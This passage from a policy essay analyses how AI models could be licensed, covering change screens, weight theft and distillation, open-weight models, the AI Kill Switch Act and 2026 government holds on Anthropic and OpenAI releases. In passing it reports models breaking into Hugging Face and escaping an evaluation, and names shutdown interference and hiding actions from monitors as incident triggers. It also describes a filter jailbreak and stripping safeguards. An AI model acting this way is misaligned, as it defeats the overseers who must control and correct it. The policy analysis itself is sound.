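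The medical software performs only one task, though, and doctors can usually find out whether an alarm was correct. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and post-training for one of them can affect the others, as the experiment with insecure code showed. A plan for a frontier model would have to include broad tests for unexpected behavior, a gradual release to a small share of users and a fast way to undo the update.

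### A change screen for AI

A developer can't predict every change in a plan. For the rest, an AI regulator could borrow from section 50.59, the rule that tells nuclear operators which changes they can make without permission. The developer would compare each change with the version the regulator had last approved. It might need permission if the change would do any of the following:

1. raise the system's ability to do a dangerous task by more than an agreed margin
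2. remove or weaken a safeguard that the safety case relies on
3. give the model a tool, or freedom to act without supervision, that the safety case doesn't cover
4. allow more computing time per answer, or more agents working together, than testers had tried
5. open the system to a riskier group of users
6. make the system's behavior harder to monitor
7. replace an approved test with a different method

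The last item would stop a developer from making a model look safer by switching to an easier test, much as the nuclear rule restricts new methods of analysis.

OpenAI's March update to its model's tone would probably pass this screen. The company would still have to run the standard tests, since post-training can have surprising effects, but it could record the results and go ahead. Anthropic's restriction on which web addresses its agents could open would pass easily. Its browser tool would need permission if the safety case had relied on the model being unable to operate websites. The feature that lets one agent run many others would also need permission if testers had tried only a few agents at once.

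OpenAI's accidental cut to thinking time posed no safety risk, but an accidental increase might. Engineers can't screen a change they don't know they have made, so a developer would need software that records every setting and alerts them when one changes unexpectedly.

The screen would also need a baseline as specific as a nuclear plant's safety report. The baseline would identify the exact weights, system prompt, filters and tools, the groups of users, and the longest thinking time tested. It would describe the main ways the system could contribute to a catastrophe and the abilities each would require. For each ability, it would give the test results and explain how hard the testers had tried to bring it out. It would also state which safeguards the developer relied on and how well they had to work. A good safety case would contain most of this, but the regulator would have to approve it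 before the developer could use it to screen changes.

This baseline would go out of date even if the developer changed nothing. Someone might publish a new jailbreak, or find a prompting method that made the model much better at a dangerous task. The developer would have to repeat the tests regularly, perhaps every six months, and update the baseline after any such discovery.

Small changes would be difficult to measure. Suppose a model can solve 40 percent of hacking tasks of a certain kind. On a test with 100 randomly chosen tasks, chance alone could produce any score between 30 and 50 percent. A rule that required permission for a 5-point increase would often stop harmless updates and miss dangerous ones. To reduce the uncertainty to about 5 points in either direction, testers would need roughly 370 tasks. For biological weapons, where realistic tests are expensive and sometimes too dangerous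 to run, it may be impossible to provide that many. The regulator would then have to set the limit well below the level it considered dangerous.

The developer would first decide for itself whether each change needed permission, so inspectors would need to check the changes it made without asking. Suppose it asked permission for 10 of its 116 changes and should have asked about 5 of the other 106. Inspectors who examined 20 of those 106 at random would have about a two-in-three chance of picking at least one of the five. They could improve their chances by concentrating on new tools and weight updates. A developer that repeatedly got these decisions wrong could lose the right to make them, and would then have to wait for approval like any developer without an accepted baseline.

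## Which license still works when a model is copied

A developer can screen changes only to the copies of a model that it controls, and anyone who has the weights can make another copy. A model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. The copy is as capable as the original, but it comes without the developer's filters, account monitoring or engineers.

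Aviation regulators can give each airliner its own airworthiness certificate because airliners can't be copied quickly. Because AI models can be, a regulator that licenses a company may find that someone else has a copy of its model, and a regulator that approves a set of weights may not know who has them.

### One model, five holders

Suppose an American company trains a frontier model and gets whatever license the law requires. It offers the model through its own service and also lets a cloud company host it. A customer uses the developer's servers to fine-tune the model, or train it further, on the customer's own examples. A year later the developer publishes the weights and a stranger downloads them. A thief may also have stolen the weights before any of this happened.

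| Holder | Developer license | Model approval | Deployment permit | What revocation would achieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Binds the developer in all its frontier work | Binds the developer for these weights | Binds the developer for each service | The developer switches off its service |
| Cloud host | Binds the host only through its contract with the developer | Binds the host if the law forbids offering unapproved models | Binds the host if it offers the service | The host switches off its service, if the order covers it |
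| Customer who fine-tunes | Binds the developer, which controls the servers | Unclear, because the weights have changed | Binds the customer if it sells a product based on the model | The developer cuts off the customer's version |
| Downloader | Binds the downloader only if it is also a covered developer | Binds businesses if the law forbids using unapproved models | Binds a downloader that opens a service to others | Law-abiding businesses stop, but the copies still work |
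| Thief | Binds only the victim | No practical effect | No practical effect | The victim stops, but the thief doesn't |

All three licenses work well against the developer, which can cut off its users quickly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

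Requiring the cloud host to hold its own permit would be simpler than regulating it through the developer's license. A regulator could let the developer share weights only with hosts that agree by contract to the same security and shutdown duties, but if a host broke that contract, the regulator could punish only the developer.

A customer who fine-tunes a model through the developer's service never receives the weights, so the developer can check the training examples, test the result and keep its filters in place. It is harder to decide whether the original model's approval covers the modified version. Training on a few thousand examples can change a model's behavior, but it would use far less than a third of the original computing power, the threshold at which the EU's guidelines make a modifier responsible. The campaign group ControlAI proposes an extra license for companies that build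 applications on a licensed model, to keep their modifications within the safety rules.

A developer can't take back a model's weights once it has published them. *A Roadmap for Regulating Generative AI* (GlobeSt, 2023) reports that Meta could not remove its LLaMA model from the internet after someone leaked it online in 2023. Revoking a model's approval after publication would depend on users deleting their copies, which a hospital would probably do but a criminal would not. The approval before publication is therefore the one that matters, and the regulator would have to assume that users will remove the safeguards.

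Someone who steals a model is already breaking the law and won't apply for a license. Revoking the victim's license might punish carelessness, but it wouldn't recover the stolen copy. A license can help only by making the theft less likely.

### Copying abilities without the weights

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires similar abilities. The copier sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The weights never leave the original developer's servers, so even perfect security for them would not prevent distillation.

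The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, cites federal investigations which found that major Chinese developers had extracted abilities from American frontier models, using fake accounts and networks of intermediaries to hide who was asking. The committees conclude that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted this way, although the share is difficult to measure from outside.

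A copier can make each account look ordinary by spreading questions across many of them. A copier who asked 200 questions a day from each of 10,000 accounts would collect 2 million answers daily, but each account would look much like a busy programmer's.

Approval of the original model does not cover a model distilled from it, which has different weights and may have none of the same safeguards. The distilled model would need its own approval if it met the coverage trigger. But distillation makes abilities cheaper to acquire, so it can increase the number of dangerous developers below the trigger.

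A developer license could require the company to look for groups of accounts that behave alike, and a deployment permit could require identity checks for heavy users. Anthropic wants developers to be able to report distillation attacks to the government and to each other, which is important because a copier blocked by one company can move to another. None of these measures would completely stop a patient copier, since a useful model has to answer questions.

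### Open-weight models in late 2026

The best open-weight models are now a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured each open model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of tests. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

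Other measures give different answers. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January at four months on its general index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag in cyber abilities. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, possibly because developers can tune a model to tests they have seen. All these figures exclude unreleased closed models, so the lag behind the true frontier is probably longer.

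Chinese companies have led the release of open-weight models this year. Lambert's (2026) timeline of major open-weight releases, in *Open Language Models*, lists four for 2026 up to October, all Chinese: GLM-5, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 from Zhipu, and Kimi K3 from Moonshot. Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in November.

The House Homeland Security Committee says an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee estimates that someone could remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A license that kept Mythos Preview from the public would have given defenders about five months to fix their software, which is a real benefit but much less than a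 lasting ban would provide.

American companies have adopted Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best American ones. The House investigation looked at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they used the models for customer assistance, programming and inventory. *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that an Airbnb assistant based on Alibaba's Qwen models handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts.

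### What a domestic license can do about foreign developers

An American developer license could cover a Chinese company that sells access to its models in the United States, but it would do little about one that gives its weights away. There was no sale to forbid in the case of Airbnb or DoorDash, which had neither paid a Chinese developer nor had a commercial agreement with one, according to Bot Mutiny. Zhipu is already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, but that list restricts exports to the company and doesn't stop Americans from downloading its models.

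The law would have to regulate the American user instead. It could bar businesses from using an unapproved model, or require a permit for certain services based on one. Large companies would probably comply. But a model can be hard to recognize after a few companies have modified and renamed it, and the House committees found that much of the use of Chinese models is already hard to track.

Model approval has an advantage here. A regulator can download Moonshot's weights and test them as thoroughly as it likes, even though it can't inspect the company's offices in Beijing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has already judged Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks. The regulator would lack the developer's own evidence, such as records of the training data and of problems during training. It would also have to decide who should apply for approval,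 since a foreign developer with no American sales has little reason to.

No American license would affect an attacker abroad. Over a few days in late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a free Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

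A domestic license could increase the use of foreign models. If American developers needed approval to publish weights and Chinese developers did not, American businesses that wanted a downloadable model would have fewer domestic ones to choose from. Washington debated a ban on open weights this summer and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

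China could solve part of the problem itself. The House committees mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. An agreement between the two governments to test models before publishing their weights would do more than either country's license alone, but neither government could retrieve weights already public.

### Security before training

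Since nobody can recall a stolen copy, the best time to impose security conditions is before the weights exist. Smith would require secure facilities and hardware, limits on who can access the model, and a program to detect disloyal employees.

A developer license is well suited to requiring security against theft, because the same security program can protect every model the company trains. An approval that begins before training could also require it. A deployment permit could reward good security after training, but the model might already have been stolen by then.

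Licensing also creates new opportunities for theft, because outside evaluators and government testers may need copies of a model with the safeguards removed. Anthropic would therefore require anyone with such access to have security that matches the danger. A regulator could reduce the risk further by testing the model on the developer's own computers, so that the weights never leave them.

### Licenses to possess or transfer weights

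A government could also make it illegal to hold or pass on certain weights without permission. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memo from 2024, describes a system with separate licenses for hardware, for creating a frontier model and for distributing it. The memo concludes that existing law could not support the whole system, so Congress would have to act.

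Export controls can require a license to send secret software to another country, but they generally don't apply to software that its owner has published. A company might therefore need permission to send its model's weights to one foreign partner but not to publish them.

The US program for dangerous pathogens, which Anderljung and colleagues cited as a precedent, fits better. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, Congress authorized the government to regulate the possession, use and transfer of certain biological agents and toxins. Few enough laboratories work with these materials for officials to know which ones do.

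The same is true of a closed model's weights. The developer, a few cloud hosts and perhaps some evaluators would be the only legal holders. Each could register its copies and get permission before making another. If the weights appeared elsewhere, investigators could start with those few holders.

A possession license would be much harder to enforce once thousands of people had downloaded the weights. Police would have to search private computers for a file that its owner could rename or encrypt. Such searches are the threat to personal liberty that worries Ball and Ramakrishnan. A rule against publishing weights might also face a First Amendment challenge, because American courts are suspicious of laws that require permission to publish. A possession license therefore works best for weights that are still secret.

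### Hosts, data centers and chips

Most people who use a large open-weight model don't own a computer that can run it, so they rent one or pay a host to run the model for them. A duty on hosts could therefore cover many copies at once. The Future of Life Institute has similarly recommended requiring computing providers to cut off customers they know are using their services to host models that help create harmful deepfakes.

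A rule that depends on what the host knew is weakest for companies that only rent out servers, because they may not know what their customers are running. A host that offers a menu of models knows what is on it and can remove one after a regulator revokes its approval. A server company could check files against a list of hashes, but changing a single number in the weights produces a different hash. It could also test how a model behaves, but many customers would object to that much inspection.

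Microsoft proposed in its May 2023 blueprint, *Governing AI*, that AI systems controlling critical infrastructure, such as the power grid, run only in licensed data centers. The data center's operator could then stop the system if the company using it failed to. Jason Matheny, the president of the research organization RAND, suggested that summer that a federal regulator could track and license large concentrations of AI chips, because so few organizations buy that many (GlobeSt).

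ControlAI would require a license for data centers capable of more than 10^17 operations a second, and would require them to track their hardware and check who their customers are. A data center running nonstop at that speed would take more than three years to reach 10^25 operations, ControlAI's threshold for licensing a training run. The rule would therefore apply to almost anyone training a frontier model in a single data center.

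A data center license would not catch most people running a copy. Eight high-end chips in a single server can hold a trillion-parameter model and would probably fall below the licensing threshold. If the government lowered the threshold far enough to include such a server, it would have to license thousands of universities and ordinary businesses. Data center licenses are a good way to control training but a poor way to find copies.

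*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that would perform operations only if they had a valid cryptographic license. If the license had to be renewed every month, even someone running stolen weights would eventually need permission to keep using such a chip. But the chips already in use don't have this feature, and other countries could make chips without it. The license would also apply to the chip rather than the model, so a thief could run stolen weights on a chip licensed for something else.

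### The AI Kill Switch Act

On July 23, 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful models. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from running, end all access to it, or suspend particular users. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps. Such incidents include a model interfering with its own shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, or unintentionally causing at least 10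 deaths or $100 million in damage.

The company would have to obey the order even while it appealed. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and appeal to a federal court of appeals within 60 days. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The company would also have to preserve the weights so that investigators could study the model, but the file could then still be stolen.

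This is a power to block, since nobody would need permission to release a model. It would cover only companies that operate a model, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar connection, and, together with their affiliates, earn at least $500 million a year from it. Of the five holders in the example, an order could reach the developer and perhaps a very large cloud host. The developer could cut off the customer's fine-tuned version at the same time. A small host would be exempt, as would someone who downloaded the weights for personal, academic or noncommercial use. The bill does not require the developer to act on downloaded or stolen copies, which the developer could not shut down anyway.

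The revenue test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. If that means revenue from one particular model, a model in its first year would not count, even though people may know least about its dangers then. The Department of Homeland Security could close some of these gaps, because it would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year and consider how companies make weights available.

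The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which began during an internal evaluation and involved an unreleased model. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to companies because of the models they offer to others. The government could still argue that the test was no longer controlled once the models had escaped, and that OpenAI's other products brought the company under the law.

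Lieu said in August that the bill was urgent because advanced closed-weight models were already hacking other companies. OpenAI could shut those models down because it was running them. If the same attack had come from downloaded weights on rented servers, investigators would have had to find each server, and the bill would not have required most server owners to shut the models down.

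## How much power each license gives the government

Congress hasn't passed the AI Kill Switch Act, but in June 2026 the Trump administration got two companies to withhold models without it. Anthropic took its newest models offline worldwide in response to a letter from the Commerce Department. Two weeks later, the White House asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, and OpenAI delayed the public release until July. These events are the best evidence so far of what officials do when they can hold a model back.

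### A voluntary review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would then decide which models were "covered frontier models".

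The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model it was building was covered, and give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The developer and the government would choose those partners together.

The order includes a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The disclaimer limits only how officials may read that section. Another section preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including the power to require export licenses. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

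The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary review could miss developers that declined to take part. Federal computer systems holding sensitive details about models could also attract attackers.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong filters and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few Project Glasswing partners could use it, for defensive work. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The company could not tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone.

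Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's filters. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Reuters' *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports that Anthropic complained at the time that the government had given it no specific details of the concern. Officials may also have feared that a group linked to China would use the technique, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* notes that this rests on anonymous sources.

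The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce most likely used a 2018 export control law. That law lets the department tell a company in a private letter that it needs a license for an activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, but it had never used one to cut off every foreign national in the world.

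Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, although it also flags harmless programming requests more often. On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attached conditions to lifting the restrictions, citing a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to meet its commitments.

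### GPT-5.6 and the customer list

In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

OpenAI agreed. On June 26 it opened a preview to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that Sam Altman told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer."

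OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* argued that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer networks. In OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

Commerce's testing center, CAISI, examined the model further while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given the company its approval, and OpenAI announced a public launch for July 9. A White House official disputed that description, telling Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide for themselves when and how widely to release a model.

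After lifting the controls on Anthropic, however, Lutnick had written that officials worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Both statements may be literally true, because Commerce imposed a legal requirement on Anthropic, while the White House only made a request to OpenAI. But OpenAI had good reason to agree, because it had just seen a competitor lose its two best products for two weeks.

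The customer lists continued after GPT-5.6. In mid-July, CNBC reported that organizations now needed government approval to join Anthropic's Glasswing or OpenAI's Daybreak. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the White House again called participation voluntary.

### The unpublished framework

In early August the administration finished the voluntary framework that the executive order had called for, but kept it private. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing sources, reported that month that the framework covered closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define either phrase, and that it excluded open-weight models. During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Various officials, rather than a single agency, would take part in the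 review.

Companies at the August meeting could not photograph or scan the document, so they had to work partly from memory. In September, one source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the definition amounted to the government telling developers they would know a new frontier model when they were making one.

Classification explains only part of this secrecy. The executive order classifies the cyber tests but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that the government had no plan to broadcast a document just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

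The release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to business customers on September 3 went more smoothly. It was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber abilities. Altman told Axios that the government's review was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it" (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the government had not asked for any changes. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) notes that the review was not an approval, because the framework doesn't offer one.

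Anthropic also released successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which it said matched or exceeded the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 in its own tests. The Pentagon reaffirmed its own ban on Mythos on September 3 (Semafor, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026), but by September 9 Fable 5.1 was available on Anthropic's platform for government customers (FedScoop, *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government*, 2026).

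The framework was still secret in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic points that remained unclear, such as which models the framework covered and whether developers could still share models with foreign governments. The administration does not seem to have published any account of how it has handled releases since then.

### What was the license object?

The June order had features of all three kinds of license. It named two models, as a model approval would, and restricted who could use them, as a deployment permit would. Commerce then lifted the order in return for commitments by the company. Some of these covered models that didn't exist yet, which is closer to a developer license.

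The main technical change during those weeks was a better filter. Anthropic's account mentions no change to the model's weights. Officials also let Mythos 5 return first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, because only a few American organizations would use it. A regulator that judged only the weights would have had no basis for treating the two products differently, so in this respect the episode supports deployment permits.

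It also shows a weakness of orders that name particular models. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 from OpenAI and Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI, could identify the same software flaws. Every model it tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. If these tests were representative, a foreign attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have done the same work with a Chinese model.

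The commitments Anthropic made to get two models back may matter longest, because they also cover later models. Commerce has threatened to reimpose the controls, which gives it a way to enforce these commitments, even though Congress never decided what a frontier developer should have to promise. The dispute over two models gave the government some of the influence that a developer license would have given it.

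### Caution or retaliation?

The administration has defended its actions in general terms, citing the risk that military or intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia could misuse advanced models. On June 30 CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most capable models to nuclear weapons. An official who accepted that comparison would not wait for proof before acting on a report that someone had bypassed a model's safeguards three days after launch. The pressure also led to a better filter within weeks.

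Anthropic replies that the technique exposed only routine defensive work, in an area its filters blocked as an extra margin of safety. It adds that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the original safeguards were probably strong enough that a worldwide shutdown looks excessive. But this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion, and the company had an interest in playing down the problem.

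The most suspicious critics point out that the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, after a dispute over a contract for classified systems. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concedes that the June order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects that this administration has a record of using federal power against its enemies, so nobody should have to trust its motives.

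The request to OpenAI is some evidence against simple retaliation, because OpenAI had signed a Pentagon contract and still had to limit its launch. But that request concerned a future model, while the order to Anthropic took existing products away from customers. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale even though Anthropic's tests suggested it could do what had worried officials about Fable 5. The government may have had classified information that explained the difference, but outsiders can't tell without a published explanation.

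### What each license lets officials threaten

A developer license lets officials make the largest threat, since it covers all of a company's frontier work. Officials would rarely carry out the threat, but a company might give up a great deal to avoid the risk. The government is also a customer, and a June presidential memorandum directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. An official negotiating the price or terms of a contract for these models could hint that the company's license was coming up for review.

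Model approval lets the government threaten a developer more often, though each threat is smaller. A developer that released four models a year would need approval four times, and officials could seek a concession each time. They could apply pressure just by delaying approval. The best open-weight model is only about three months behind, so a 30-day delay could use up about a third of a leading developer's advantage over free competitors. The Center for American Progress worries that officials could secretly demand changes in what a model says as a condition of release.

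A deployment permit usually puts less of the developer's business at risk, since the company can keep its other services. But if the permit names customers, it also gives the government power over them. The Center for American Progress imagines officials choosing the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. The companies approved for GPT-5.6 got about a two-week head start over their rivals. This may have mattered little to most of them, but a bank with early access to a model that finds software flaws could fix its systems before attackers got the same tool.

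Permits for named customers are probably the easiest to abuse quietly. A rejected customer might never learn that it had been considered, and the developer would have little reason to challenge the government over one sale. Permits based on nationality cause a different problem. Some European lawmakers responded to the June order by calling American control over access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI.

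### Would a license protect the largest companies?

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, argues in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) that licensing AI would limit competition. Broadcasters received FCC licenses to use radio frequencies and were supposed to serve the public in return, for example by offering diverse voices. Over time the industry persuaded the government to weaken or drop many of these duties, but companies kept the right to exclude competitors. Wheeler expects AI licenses to enrich established companies in the same way.

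Two radio stations can't broadcast on the same frequency in the same place without interfering with each other, so the FCC has to exclude someone. The comparison is limited because an AI regulator could license every developer that met its standard. Wheeler's alternative is a federal agency that would hold everyone who offers AI to standards for its effects. His example is the FCC's rules for devices that emit radio signals, which applied even to a talking Elmo doll. But such rules can also require approval before sale, so his example is a stronger argument against exclusive licenses than against testing products.

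Expensive licenses could keep out new companies even if the government put no limit on how many it issued. A developer license would be hardest on a startup about to reach the frontier, like the fictional Unicorn AI. Under model approval, companies would pay for each release, and a delay would hurt a company with one product more than a company with ten.

Wheeler also warned in 2024 that people would get around a license by using open models, just as pirate radio stations broadcast without one. The August framework leaves this gap open by excluding all open-weight models. That protects small developers from a burdensome review, but it also means the government won't review open models as they catch up with closed ones.

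In 2026, two of the largest companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, lost sales while their models were delayed, but they also learned rules that others could not read. Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know the thresholds or who the trusted partners were. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says that the White House largely left open-source developers out of its preview, and that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted the framework published. A startup deciding whether to train a larger model can plan for a strict rule much more easily than for one it has never seen.

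### Licensing and free speech

The First Amendment objection to a ban on publishing weights could apply to other licensing rules too. A developer could challenge model approval as a prior restraint, which is a rule that makes people get permission before they publish something. It could argue that its model's answers are speech, that users have a right to receive them, or that publishing weights is like publishing a book.

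Courts have not settled whether a model's outputs or weights count as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech. The closest precedent on weights is a case about encryption software. In the 1990s the government required an export license to publish such software online, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued. An appeals panel ruled in his favor in 1999, partly because programmers use source code to exchange ideas. The court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final ruling. The argument is weaker for AI models because people don't exchange ideas by reading weights.

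Supporters of licensing can also reply that the regulator would judge what a model can do rather than the opinions it expresses. A test of whether a model can break into a computer network has little to do with politics. This reply is good as long as the criteria stay that narrow. China's review of chatbots mostly checks what they might say, and an American official with the power to approve models could be tempted to do the same. In 2025 President Trump signed an order against "woke AI," although it applied only to AI that federal agencies buy.

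Model approval raises the constitutional problem of prior restraint most directly, because an official would decide whether each model could be released. A developer license might raise it too. England once licensed printers as well as individual books, and American hostility to prior restraints comes partly from that history. A deployment license, such as a permit to sell a diagnostic assistant to hospitals, looks more like ordinary business regulation.

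Avoiding a formal license might not solve the problem either. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech the officials dislike. That ruling would be hard to apply to the officials' request about GPT-5.6, since they cited security and OpenAI went along without suing. It would matter more if officials made the same kind of request to change a model's political answers.

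### Limits on the licensing power

In 1965 the Supreme Court set limits on licensing systems that affect speech. Maryland required theaters to submit films to a state board before showing them, and Ronald Freedman, who ran a theater in Baltimore, refused. The Court ruled for Freedman, holding that the censor must carry the burden of proof and decide quickly, and that the theater must be able to get a prompt decision from a court.

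AI licensing might not have to meet the same standard, especially on the burden of proof, which prior approval puts on the developer. But quick decisions and access to a court would help under any of the three licenses.

The government would first have to publish its criteria. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale to rate jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they enable, how easily someone could turn them into a real attack, and how easily others could find them. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same things. The companies drafting the scale would benefit from a lenient one, so government experts should set the official version.

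Some secrecy would still make sense. If the NSA published its test questions, developers could train their models to pass them, and attackers might learn which skills to look for. But the government could keep the questions secret while publishing the rules on which developers are covered, who makes the decision and how long it can take.

Equal treatment would mean running the same test on comparable models from different companies. If GPT-5.5 had produced the same results as Fable 5, Commerce would have had to restrict both, restrict neither, or explain the difference. Anthropic wants the government to have the legal power to block unsafe deployments, and also asks for rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. For deployment permits, the government could define the kinds of customer that qualify, such as hospitals with a certain level of security, instead of choosing individual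 customers. It could also publish how many applicants it approved and rejected.

A company that faces a restriction should get specific reasons, because it would need them to fix the problem or challenge the decision. Some of those reasons may be classified, but judges already examine classified evidence in private in some national security cases.

A deadline helps only if the law specifies what happens when the agency misses it. If the developer must keep waiting, an understaffed agency can block a model by doing nothing. Letting the developer release the model would instead require officials to justify any further delay. A compromise would let the developer go ahead unless the agency got a short extension from a court. An order to withdraw a model already in use should expire unless the government renews it, as emergency orders do under the FRONTIER Act.

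The Center for American Progress would give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Congress moves too slowly for an override to have helped Fable 5, which was back in less than three weeks. Courts can act faster, but only if the law lets companies sue, as the Senate proposal would. The 2018 export control law exempts decisions made under it from the general statute that companies use to challenge federal agencies. A law that used permits for named customers would also need to let rejected customers sue, because the developer might not do it for them.
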